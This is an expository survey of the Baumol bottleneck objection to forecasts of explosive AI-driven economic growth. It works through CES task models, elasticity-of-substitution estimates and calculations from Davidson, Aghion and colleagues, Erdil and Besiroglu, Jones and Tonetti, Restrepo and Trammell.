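# Baumol bottlenecks as an objection to forecasts of explosive growth from AI

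## Baumol's cost disease and the forecasts it is used against

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to 30% or more. Several growth economists doubt this, based on an argument that goes back to a 1967 paper by William Baumol. An economy depends on many different tasks, and if machines take over most of them, the few that still need people will hold back total output. Each of those remaining tasks is a bottleneck, or what the economist Charles Jones calls a "weak link". The two sides share most of their theory but disagree about how tight the bottlenecks would be and how long they would last.

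### Sectors that improve at different speeds

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided economic activities into two groups. In manufacturing, labour is only a means of making the product. Buyers of an air conditioner do not care how many hours of work went into it, so firms can cut those hours year after year. In other activities, the labour is itself the product. A half-hour piece for horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and neither critics nor audience would welcome an attempt to reduce it. Baumol placed teaching in the same group, because parents judge a school partly by how few pupils share a teacher. The idea grew out of a study of the performing arts by Baumol and William Bowen, which Gray (2018) credits with the first diagnosis of the "cost disease".

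Workers can change jobs, so wages in the two groups rise more or less together. A sector's cost per unit stays level if its productivity rises as fast as wages, but rises with wages if its productivity doesn't grow. If wages grow by 2% a year, for example, a concert costs 2% more to put on each year, however well the orchestra is managed. Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to become more expensive in this way and to take a rising share of spending and labour.

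Rising costs alone do not explain the rising share, since customers may buy less. Baumol thought this had happened to fine handmade pottery and stately houses. But families kept paying for college as fees rose. If productivity grows slowly in one sector and people keep buying its output in the same proportion to everything else, labour has to move into that sector.

Suppose people consume two goods in equal amounts, and the economy has one unit of labour to divide between them. Productivity stays at 1 in the slow good and is p in the fast good. Equal output then requires a fraction p/(1 + p) of the labour to work on the slow good, so output of each good is also p/(1 + p).

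| Productivity in the fast good | Output of each good | Labour making the slow good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 99.9% |

The first tenfold improvement raises output by 82% and the second by 9%. All later improvements together add at most 1%, because output can never pass 1, the amount of the slow good that the whole workforce could make. Baumol derived the growth rate for the general case. Here it equals r/(1 + p), where r is the yearly growth of productivity in the fast good. With r at 10%, the economy grows by 5% a year at the start, by 0.9% when p has reached 10, and by 0.1% when p has reached 100. Growth slows even though productivity in the fast sector keeps rising by 10% a year, because hardly anyone works there any more. If productivity in the slow good rose by 1% a year, the economy's growth would settle at 1% instead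 of zero.

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang apply the same reasoning to AI in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. In their imaginary economy, people write think-pieces and construct buildings, and AI speeds up only the writing. Making writing a hundred times faster might then only double the size of the economy, which is the rise from 0.50 to 0.99 in the table.

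The assumption of equal amounts of both goods is extreme. Baumol called the difference between the two groups a matter of degree, and noted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity. A listener who accepts a recording in place of a concert doesn't need the horn players to perform live. Economists try to measure how far people can make such substitutions across the whole economy.

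### Tasks and the elasticity of substitution

Recent versions of the argument focus on tasks more than sectors. A task is one step in producing goods, services or ideas, and it is automated when machines or software, which economists count as capital, replace human labour in doing it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combined this account of automation with Baumol's argument and concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti later simulated such an economy and found that automation speeds up growth, but remarkably slowly.

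The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which buyers use two tasks when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% more expensive relative to the other, buyers cut their relative use of it by only about 5%, so its share of their spending rises, which is the cost disease. If σ is one, the fall in relative use offsets the rise in relative price, and spending shares stay the same. If σ is above one, spending shifts away from the task that becomes more expensive.

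Economists usually build σ into a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, a formula that turns quantities of tasks into output. For two equally important tasks it reads

Y = A × (½ X₁^ρ + ½ X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two tasks, and A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. The substitution parameter ρ is another way to express σ and is negative when σ is below one. Models of the whole economy replace the two tasks with a continuum and the sum with an integral, but they behave the same way. The next table shows what happens when the first task stays at 1, the second rises from 1 to 100, and A equals 1.

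| σ | ρ | Output after the hundredfold rise | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | −∞ | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30.25 | none |

When σ is below one, every task is essential, and output cannot rise past a ceiling that depends on the scarce task, however much the economy has of the others. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(X₁X₂), a form economists call Cobb-Douglas, and output can rise without limit as one task grows, though each further increase adds less. With a σ of 2, the economy could drop the first task altogether and still produce 25. The two-good example is the fixed-proportions case, except that workers could move into producing the slow good, which doubled the ceiling but did not remove it.

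### Level effects, growth effects and the 30% threshold

Growth theorists call a rise towards a ceiling a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output that leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. The Baumol objection is strongest against growth effects. Whether it also rules out a short burst of very fast growth depends on how high the ceiling is and how long the economy takes to approach it.

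Such a burst can count as explosive growth under the usual definition. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count any year in which gross world product, the world's total output, exceeds 130% of its highest previous value. They compare with the previous peak so that recovery from a disaster does not qualify. Output that doubles within two years meets this definition because it grows 41% a year, but growth of 7% a year, which doubles output in ten years, is too slow.

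### The case for explosive growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, already used the 30% threshold. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in under three. Davidson's starting point is that growth has sped up before. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%.

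Davidson explains this with the notion of an accumulable input, one that people can increase by reinvesting output. Machines have always been accumulable. In Davidson's account, labour was too until about 1880, because more output fed more people. More people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. Any number of factories can use the same design at once, so doubling the workers and factories can double output without any new ideas, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it. These increasing returns to scale make growth accelerate when every input is accumulable. Then birth rates in the richer countries began to fall as incomes rose. Extra output no longer brought extra people, and growth per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year.

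AI that could do any job more cheaply than a person would restore the feedback loop, since a firm could use its profits to build more workers. Davidson concedes that the figures for ancient output are so uncertain that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, with a single increase in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution. But models built to explain twentieth-century growth also support the argument about AI, because they give explosive growth once capital can replace labour in every task.

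Davidson's report concludes that the probability of explosive growth this century is more than 10%. An appendix puts it at about 30% under a stricter definition, in which output per person grows by more than 30% a year for more than ten years, enough to multiply it almost fourteenfold. Davidson adds that on a different day the number might have been 15% or 60%. The 30% estimate combines a chance of about 45% that AI able to do any remote worker's job arrives by 2080 with a chance of about 60% that such AI would bring explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the 30% as if it assumed that advanced AI arrives, but that assumption belongs to the 60% estimate. The 45% estimate was made in 2021 and is now out of date. The bottleneck objection applies to the 60%, which Davidson had already lowered to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks. The experts in a survey that Davidson consulted expected much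 slower growth, with a mean forecast of 2.1% a year per person up to 2100.

Erdil and Besiroglu turned the feedback loop into a testable condition. Output in their first model is Y = A × K^β, where A is total factor productivity (TFP) and K is all accumulable inputs, including AI workers. The exponent β measures returns to scale, so 1% more of those inputs yields β% more output. Investment in research, I, raises TFP at a rate proportional to I^λ/A^φ, so each advance makes the next one harder. A lasting 1% increase in research spending therefore eventually raises TFP by λ/φ per cent.

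If output rises by 1% and people reinvest a constant share of it, the extra machines and AI workers add β% to output and the extra research adds λ/φ%. If the two together exceed 1%, that is, if λ/φ + β > 1, each round of growth leads to a larger one and the growth rate climbs as the economy expands. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from a study of the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so β must exceed about 0.68. β would be 1 if every input could be copied, so it can fall well below that, because inputs such as land are fixed, and still meet the condition. Without AI workers, β is only the exponent on ordinary capital, roughly 0.3, and the sum of 0.62 is too small, which fits the absence of any acceleration since 1900. Taken literally, the equations give infinite output within a finite time, which no one believes. Davidson answers that the models can hold for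 a while before physical limits intervene.

The second argument of Erdil and Besiroglu does without new ideas. Output depends on labour, with an exponent of 0.7, and on capital, with an exponent of 0.3, and technology stands still. Because investors can now build both inputs, doubling both doubles output and diminishing returns never set in. The growth rate then depends on the share of output that people save, s, and on the cost of a digital worker, c. It exceeds 30% a year if

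c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

The estimate of c starts from a guess that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and divides a year of that computation by the amount a dollar buys. This gives about $15,000 per worker, at which a saving rate of 20% is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much.

This result is more fragile than the first. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, also within the range of expert estimates, a digital worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. Falling hardware prices would help. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that prices halve every two and a half years, which gives a tenfold drop in a little over eight years. But they leave out the cost of robot bodies, and they treat depreciation as negligible although their price for computation assumes chips that last three years. With depreciation of 30% a year, the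 required saving rate doubles to 40%. They also partly accept a different criticism, that doubling both the population and its output of the same goods makes nobody richer. AI workers are not consumers, so their output has to reach existing people as better or more plentiful goods, which may be hard without new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu say that they do not strongly endorse the calculation.

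In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the models and reached the same general result about full automation. They found that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. The result depends heavily on automation being complete. Both of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments assume that AI can substitute for human labour generally, and that the exponents stay constant however plentiful the machines become.

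Suppose instead that people must still do some of the tasks and that σ is below one. As machines multiply, the automated tasks become cheap and their share of spending falls, as the fast good's share of labour fell in Baumol's economy. The exponent β falls with it, and below 0.68 the feedback no longer sustains itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how the same can happen within AI research, if the tasks that only humans can do shrink too slowly and come to set the overall pace. Only automating more tasks can keep β up, so the outcome depends on whether automation spreads fast enough to offset the falling value of what machines already do.

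## Growth theory: when an unautomated task limits growth

Aghion and colleagues examined this race in a chapter circulated in December 2017 and published in 2019. They treat AI as the latest stage of a process that includes the spinning jenny, steam engines, electricity and computer chips, so a model of it has to fit the past as well as the future. Machines took over one task after another during the twentieth century, yet the American growth rate and the share of income going to owners of capital stayed fairly stable. An older model by Joseph Zeira, in which σ equals one, predicts that both would have risen. A σ below one can explain why they did not.

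### How automation changes the use of machines and labour

In the chapter's model, one unit of labour produces one unit of any task, and one unit of capital does the same for any automated task. People still do a fraction f of the tasks. With K units of capital and L units of labour spread evenly, each automated task gets K/(1 − f) of capital and each remaining task gets L/f of labour. Putting these amounts into the CES function gives

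Y = A × [(1 − f)^(1−ρ) K^ρ + f^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The table applies the formula to an economy with 100 tasks and 100 workers, where σ is 0.5 and A is 1. Without machines, output would be 1.

| Machines | Tasks left to people | Machines per automated task | Workers per human task | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 3.6 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 89% |
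| 10,000 | 10 | 111 | 10 | 55 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,111 | 10 | 93 | 7% |

Cutting the human tasks from 50 to 10 spreads the same 1,000 machines over more tasks and gives each human task five times as many workers. Output triples because the human tasks were in short supply. With σ below one, automation has the same effect as making workers more productive while removing some capital, rather than the effect of better machinery. Further automation stops raising output once an automated task gets no more machines than a human task gets workers, and the second row is close to that point.

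In the last two rows, the number of machines grows but no more tasks are automated. Output climbs towards a ceiling of 100, and capital's share of income falls to 7% because of the cost disease. Automating more tasks raises capital's share, while adding machines lowers it. Aghion and colleagues say economists don't know enough about how research leads to automation to predict which effect will be larger, so they work out the results for different assumed speeds of automation.

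In the chapter's main example, people automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the unautomated fraction f approaches zero but never reaches it. Effective labour, L × f^(−1/(1−σ)), rises as f falls. At σ = 0.5 it equals L/f², so automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes it grow by about 2%. The chapter's simulation uses 2% growth in effective labour, and the economy's growth settles at that rate. Capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at about a third, so workers still earn about two-thirds of income even as the fraction of tasks they do approaches zero.

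The final capital share equals (K/Y)^ρ. With σ at 0.5, this is Y/K, or one-third if the capital stock is worth three years of output. An economy reaches that ratio if it saves 21% of output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and grows by 2% a year. In *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, a review for The Unjournal, Trammell (2023) called the result a powerful argument that AI will bring "more of the same" for the foreseeable future. The model gives a reasonable account of past automation, and it allows machines to take over nearly every task without changing the growth rate.

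This balance breaks down if automation takes over more than about 8% of the remaining tasks each year, given the saving and depreciation rates above. Reinvestment can expand capital by at most 16% a year (21% minus 5%), and effective labour then grows faster than that. Capital becomes the scarce input, labour's share of income goes to zero and growth settles at 16%.

The balance also depends on automation being the only form of technical progress. In another simulation, A also rises by 2% a year, and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep capital's share constant. Growth then accelerates throughout the 150 years of automation. So a σ below one does not guarantee steady growth while people are still automating tasks.

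All these simulations hold the saving rate constant. Seth Benzell, who also reviewed the chapter for The Unjournal, considered this its main weakness. If young workers do most of the saving, automation can shift income away from them and reduce investment, in some cases by enough to lower output.

### Automating research

The chapter applies the same approach to research. Workers produce goods with the help of ideas, so Y = A × L, while researchers and machines produce the ideas. If φ again measures how quickly research gets harder,

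growth rate of A = R/A^φ,

where R combines the research tasks in a CES function. When σ is below one and machines are plentiful, R depends on the number of researchers and on the share f of research tasks that they still do.

Suppose a new tool halves f, and nobody automates anything further. With σ at 0.5, R quadruples and A at first grows four times as fast. Easier discoveries then run out sooner, and growth returns to its old rate. If λ is one, Bloom's estimate implies a φ of about 3, and A ends up 59% higher than it would have been without the tool. This is a level effect, and the faster growth would last only if φ were zero.

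The initial speed-up can still be large. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculated it for a research budget of which a third goes to machines and other non-labour inputs, again with σ at 0.5. If those inputs became infinitely productive but people kept all their present tasks, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of them, because it cannot replace a particle accelerator or a laboratory building, the figure would be 1.44. Taking over human tasks makes much more difference:

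| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed of research (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

These limits assume that machines are infinitely productive at every task they do. A tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI takes over roughly half of the human tasks. If AI does 60% of them, a tenfold speed-up requires machines about 100 times as productive as today's, and at 80% it requires machines only about ten times as productive. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

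The calculation gives the initial progress per dollar, so it does not conflict with the level effect. It also covers one field at a time. Fields that advance slowly would hold back the whole economy even if others sped up tenfold. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

If people keep automating research, faster growth can last. The growth rate of A is then the growth rate of effective research labour divided by φ. With φ at 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes effective research labour grow by 2% and A by 4%. Faster growth lasts only if the number of machines grows faster than effective research labour, as it does when φ is below one. With φ at 3 and a constant population, output grows too slowly to supply enough machines, so machines become the scarce research input and growth fades.

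### Type I and Type II explosions

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by some finite date (a mathematical singularity).

Full automation of goods production gives a Type I explosion if technology keeps improving. Output becomes A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is capital, so capital grows at the rate sA − δ, where s is the saving rate and δ is the depreciation rate. Every improvement in A permanently raises the growth rate. Trammell pointed out that this holds even if a fixed number of human researchers do all the research and A rises ever more slowly.

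Full automation of research can give a Type II explosion even while workers still produce all the goods. Capital replaces researchers, so the growth rate of A is K/A^φ. Better ideas raise output, which pays for more capital. A simplified version of the model lets A stand in for K, so that

dA/dt = A^(2−φ).

With starting level A₀ and φ below one, the solution is

A(t) = [A₀^(−(1−φ)) − (1 − φ)t]^(−1/(1−φ)).

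The expression in square brackets reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, at

t* = 1/[(1 − φ) × A₀^(1−φ)].

A₀^(1−φ) is the growth rate at the start, so the date of the explosion can be calculated from that rate and φ. If growth starts at 2% a year and φ is 0.5, the explosion comes after 100 years. Growth reaches only 4% after 50 years, but 20% after 90 and 200% after 99. The chapter also proves the result with capital as a separate variable. If φ is above one, growth slows instead. Bloom's estimate implies a φ of about 3, which rules out an explosion from automated research alone.

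If σ is below one, these results require machines to do every task in the automated sector. If people keep even a small fixed fraction of those tasks, their labour eventually limits output and growth does not explode. The chapter fixes the pace of research automation in advance, which leaves out a possible exception that Trammell noted. Technological progress may itself bring more automation, and growth can then be explosive for some parameter values.

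With σ equal to one, partial automation can be enough. If machines do a share a of the tasks in goods production and a share b of those in research, a Type II explosion occurs when

a + b/φ > 1.

This is Erdil and Besiroglu's condition with the shares of automated tasks in place of the exponents. If machines do half the tasks in both sectors, the condition holds only if φ is below one. With φ at about 3, machines would have to do about 76% of the tasks in each sector. One step in the published proof was wrong. In his annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones credits Philip Trammell with finding the mistake and supplying a correct proof. He also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro that he calls elegant.

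When machines do everything in both sectors, a and b both equal one, and the condition holds for every positive φ. So in this model, general AI would always cause a Type II explosion, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell thought this should have been the chapter's main result and complained that it "is not even quite stated".

If σ is above one, growth can explode without any new automation, because research doesn't need people and ordinary investment is enough to drive it. Aghion and colleagues take the fact that growth hasn't exploded as one reason to think σ is below one.

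### Three bottlenecks

The chapter describes three ways bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth. The simplest, which underlies the Baumol objection, is that AI may never learn to do some essential task.

Ideas may also get harder to find. This happens today partly because researchers have to master more and more existing knowledge before adding to it, a problem that an AI able to absorb far more than a person might avoid. But AI could not fix a shortage of good ideas left to discover. In the chapter's metaphor, it may be a better fisherman, but it "would not change what is in the pond". However, under the condition a + b/φ > 1, a high φ prevents an explosion only if goods production still needs people. Once machines make the goods too, society can keep adding machines to research faster than ideas get harder to find. An absolute limit on A would rule out infinite growth, though growth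 could still settle at a high rate.

The laws of nature may limit an essential input even if machines do everything. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, but power plants improved only modestly, because thermodynamics limits how much of their heat they can turn into work. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves itself until its intelligence is unlimited. Output then explodes only if the AI can also raise productivity in physical tasks without limit.

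Economic growth did not speed up while computing improved enormously. This is good evidence that vast progress in one kind of task is not enough to raise growth, but it is weaker evidence about machines that can do most kinds. Physical limits on efficiency do not stop people from building more power plants. If machines can do all the remaining tasks cheaply, output can still grow in proportion to the number of machines, and that growth might exceed 30% a year. Inputs that nobody can multiply, such as land, limit growth more tightly.

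An appendix to the chapter describes a different kind of obstacle. If each innovation needs a human contribution and AI helps rivals replace that innovation almost at once, human research stops being profitable and growth could slow or even end.

### Work that growth does not need

The models above treat every task as equally important. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops this assumption and divides work into two kinds. If output is to grow without limit, bottleneck work must either expand without limit or become infinitely valuable at the margin. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed, at a finite price, while output grows forever. Possible examples are hospitality, crafts and customer support.

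This definition of a bottleneck is broad. In a CES function with any finite σ, the value of a task that stays fixed rises without limit as output grows, so every task is a bottleneck, even if σ is above one. Supplementary work has to enter production another way, such as a separate amount added to everything else.

Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any job given a finite amount of computing power (compute), and that compute grows without limit. All bottleneck work then becomes automated. If only people could do some of it, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, and moving compute to it would raise output. People may keep doing supplementary work because automating it is not worth the compute. Output eventually grows as fast as compute, and labour's share of income goes to zero, whereas that share stays near two-thirds in the main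 example of Aghion and colleagues. A permanently positive f therefore limits growth only if the remaining human work includes bottlenecks.

A defender of the Baumol objection would dispute Restrepo's premise, for instance because a patient may want a human therapist. Restrepo answers that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, with a system that is always available and knows the patient perfectly. That is plausible for therapy but less so for Baumol's horn quintet. Restrepo suggests that humans may well continue to perform live, but as supplementary work.

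When AGI also does research, output grows at 1 + 1/φ times the growth rate of compute. If φ is 3 and compute grows by 30% a year, output grows by 40% a year. Restrepo finds no singularity only because the model takes the growth of compute as given. If people could use the extra output to build more computers, the growth of compute would accelerate, as the growth of capital does in the chapter by Aghion and colleagues.

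### New goods and measured growth

Even full automation of the economy might not show up as explosive growth in gross domestic product (GDP). Statisticians calculate GDP growth by averaging the growth rates of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gives an example in which GDP growth falls after full automation.

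At first, people consume a single good, and its quantity x₁ grows by 2% a year. When x₁ reaches 1, an advance automates all production and makes a second good possible. People's satisfaction is log(x₁) + x₂, so each extra unit of the old good adds less satisfaction than the last, while each extra unit of the new good adds the same amount. Productivity in both goods now grows by 30% a year. People keep x₁ at 1 and put all the extra capacity into the new good, and GDP grows by 30% a year for 14 years, until x₂ is about 66.

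Then productivity in making the old good starts to double every year, while productivity in making the new one stops growing. Each time the old good's quantity doubles, its relative price halves, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP growth is therefore 100%/67, or about 1.5% a year, which is slower than before automation. Without the new good, growth would have been 100% a year, but people would have been worse off.

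Trammell distinguishes this from Baumol's argument, which concerns slow growth among goods that already exist. In the example, automation creates the good that later slows GDP down, and new goods could keep arriving. Jess Riedel replied in a comment that this is still essentially Baumol's effect, because the slowdown depends on how people value the two goods, and a slowly improving good would slow GDP in the same way if it had existed all along. The example's numbers are arbitrary, so it proves that slow measured growth is possible under full automation, but not that it is likely.

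Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that very fast growth is possible because robots able to do everything could also build more robots. Octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell sees no reason why machines could not eventually copy themselves at least as fast. But Trammell also gives a chance of about one in three that something in fixed supply will permanently hold GDP back before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. The candidates include natural resources, historical artefacts, parts of governance and the human touch.

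If nothing of that kind intervenes, Trammell still sees a one-in-four chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate, partly because of new goods. Combined with the one-in-three chance that something does intervene, this gives even odds that growth never exceeds that rate (1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2). Ten times today's rate is about the 30% threshold for explosive growth, although Trammell counts a rate only if it lasts long enough for GDP to grow tenfold.

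## Calculations of how much output partial automation would add

The limit that human tasks put on output may be far above today's level. Erdil and Besiroglu base their main reply to the Baumol objection on this possibility. They grant that people keep some tasks and calculate how far output would rise before those tasks stopped it.

### The height of the ceiling

Their model starts with a fixed stock of inputs, I, spread evenly over all tasks, so output is A × I. Machines then become so plentiful in a fraction 1 − f of the tasks that those tasks no longer hold anything back. When ρ is negative, an unlimited amount of a task adds nothing to the sum inside the CES function, so only the remaining fraction f counts. All the original inputs move there, and each remaining task gets I/f. Output becomes

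Y = A × [f × (I/f)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A × I × f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

Output has therefore risen by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), which equals (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). If people still do 10% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the factor is 10², or 100. If they do 25% and σ is one-third, the factor is 4^1.5, or 8. The multiplier on effective labour in the model of Aghion and colleagues has the same form, which is why output in their economy of 100 tasks had a ceiling of 100.

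Whether this level effect counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. At 30% a year, output grows 100-fold in about 17 and a half years and 8-fold in just under eight. Erdil and Besiroglu say the 8-fold rise would be enough if it took less than a decade. That is slightly too generous, because an 8-fold rise over ten years averages only 23% a year. But their definition requires just one year above 30%, so an uneven transition could qualify even if its average were below 30%.

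Erdil and Besiroglu list several weaknesses in the calculation. It assumes unlimited machine work. If AI could add only nine times as much work to each task as people do now, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so a large rise would first require more or better chips. They also concede that nobody has good information about f, and that the calculation itself does not imply a value below 25%. They consider the calculation less robust than their arguments from full automation.

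### Whether displaced workers can move

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, made a similar calculation and got much smaller numbers. They also let machines become infinitely productive at some tasks, but they leave the amounts of all other tasks unchanged. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)),

where f is now the share of total costs that goes to the unimproved tasks. The two meanings of f coincide if all tasks are equally important and start with equal inputs. With f at 10% and σ at 0.5, this gives a tenfold rise instead of a 100-fold one, because the freed labour and capital do not move to the remaining tasks. Moving them would put 1/f times as much into each of those tasks, and multiplying by 1/f turns Jones and Tonetti's formula into the other one.

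| f | σ | Rise in output if freed inputs stay idle | Rise if they move to the remaining tasks | Longest transition that averages 30% a year, if they move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold | 17.6 years |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4-fold | 16-fold | 10.6 years |
| 10% | 1/3 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | 13.2 years |
| 25% | 1/3 | 2-fold | 8-fold | 7.9 years |
| 10% | 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold | 12.5 years |
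| 25% | 0.3 | 1.8-fold | 7.2-fold | 7.5 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu use the smaller factor elsewhere in their paper as a minimum, and Jones and Tonetti's own account of past automation includes the gain from concentrating workers on fewer tasks, so the two formulas do not come from rival theories. The right factor for a given transition lies between the two. A programmer who loses a job this year is unlikely to be working as an electrician next year, but over 15 years many people could retrain, and young people could choose other trades from the start. The larger factor is still an upper limit, because it assumes that everyone who moves is as productive as the people already doing the work.

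Jones and Tonetti apply their formula to software, which accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. These estimates cover only the tasks that software already does, so they leave out any work that better software might take over from people.

Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and in their second, broader example they suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work that machines could do without limit. With σ at 0.3, they report an output gain of 18%, although the formula gives 19% when rounded. If all the freed inputs moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the gain would rise to 78%.

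*Consequences of automating remote work*, from Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, estimates a larger gain than 18% from almost the same experiment. It used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. In its pessimistic scenario, σ is 0.5, half of the displaced remote workers move to other tasks, and GDP roughly doubles. Two assumptions explain most of the difference between the estimates. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain to about 50%, and then letting half of the displaced workers move increases it to about 90%.

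Neither result is explosive unless the change is very fast. A doubling over ten years adds about 7% a year, and the doubling would have to happen within about two years and eight months to average 30% a year. Unless σ is much higher than 0.5, automating remote work alone is not enough for explosive growth, and the large numbers in the table depend on machines taking over most physical work too.

### Estimates of the elasticity

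Small differences in σ matter because σ appears in the exponent. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review of US estimates by Michael Knoblach and colleagues, which found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. With 10% of tasks left to people, output would rise 66-fold at the bottom of this range and almost 50 million-fold at the top, where assuming unlimited machines is no longer a harmless simplification. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that a massive rise would be blocked only if ρ were below −2, which means a σ below one-third, and that such values were perhaps outside the plausible range.

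Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, just below that limit. They cite a review in which Sebastian Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3. They also cite higher estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval.

All these studies measured the elasticity between capital and labour, but the formulas use the elasticity between tasks. If wages rise, a supermarket might cut back slightly on tasks that need a lot of labour, which is substitution between tasks. It might also install self-service tills, which moves a task from people to machines. The elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, so Jones and Tonetti treat it as an upper bound on σ. Their reasoning shows that the published estimates are too high for this purpose, but not by how much.

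They find further support in the share of business income that goes to computers and other information technology. It fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. A σ below one predicts this fall. But the share had risen from 3.7% during the late-1990s boom, so it can also rise as computing gets cheaper, while businesses are finding new uses for it.

Epoch AI argues that σ between remote and in-person work is probably well above one. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. As a proxy, it also cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour. Most were between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias suggested a value near 4. With a σ of 10, automating remote work would raise GDP more than tenfold.

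This evidence only weakly supports such a large extrapolation. The tasks people moved online in 2020 were the easiest to do there, so the shift is weak evidence about the others, and government spending was supporting the economy at the time. Epoch AI acknowledges another explanation, that much of the work done in person never needed to be. The estimates for skilled labour come from economies where the two kinds of work were in roughly normal proportions. By the time remote work was hundreds of times more plentiful, firms would already have made the easy substitutions, and σ could fall.

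It could also rise. Coey (2025), in a blog post on cost disease, points out that innovation creates new substitutes, and that large productivity gains in one sector give people a strong incentive to extend them to other sectors. Economists have no data on changes of this size, so estimates from past economies are only a rough guide in either direction.

But even Jones and Tonetti's value of σ, 0.3, allows explosive growth. If 10% of tasks remain unautomated and workers can move to them, output rises 27-fold. Much therefore depends on f. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for several decades people may still rewire renovated buildings, run kindergarten classrooms and help confused dementia patients at night. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. If so, human labour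 would no longer limit growth, whatever the value of σ, though energy or other physical inputs still could.

### Slow automation

A large rise in output can be too slow to count as explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold rise spread evenly over 80 years, or about 12% a year. This could happen if some tasks took vastly more computing power or data to automate than others, and they mention general-purpose robotics as a plausible case.

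They answer that the gap between easy and hard tasks is unlikely to be so large. In forecasts of AI development, the widest plausible gap they found between the point where AI noticeably affects the economy and full automation was a factor of about ten billion in training computation. Bigger investments, cheaper hardware and better software would close it fairly quickly, so they regard 30 to 40 years as the slowest likely transition.

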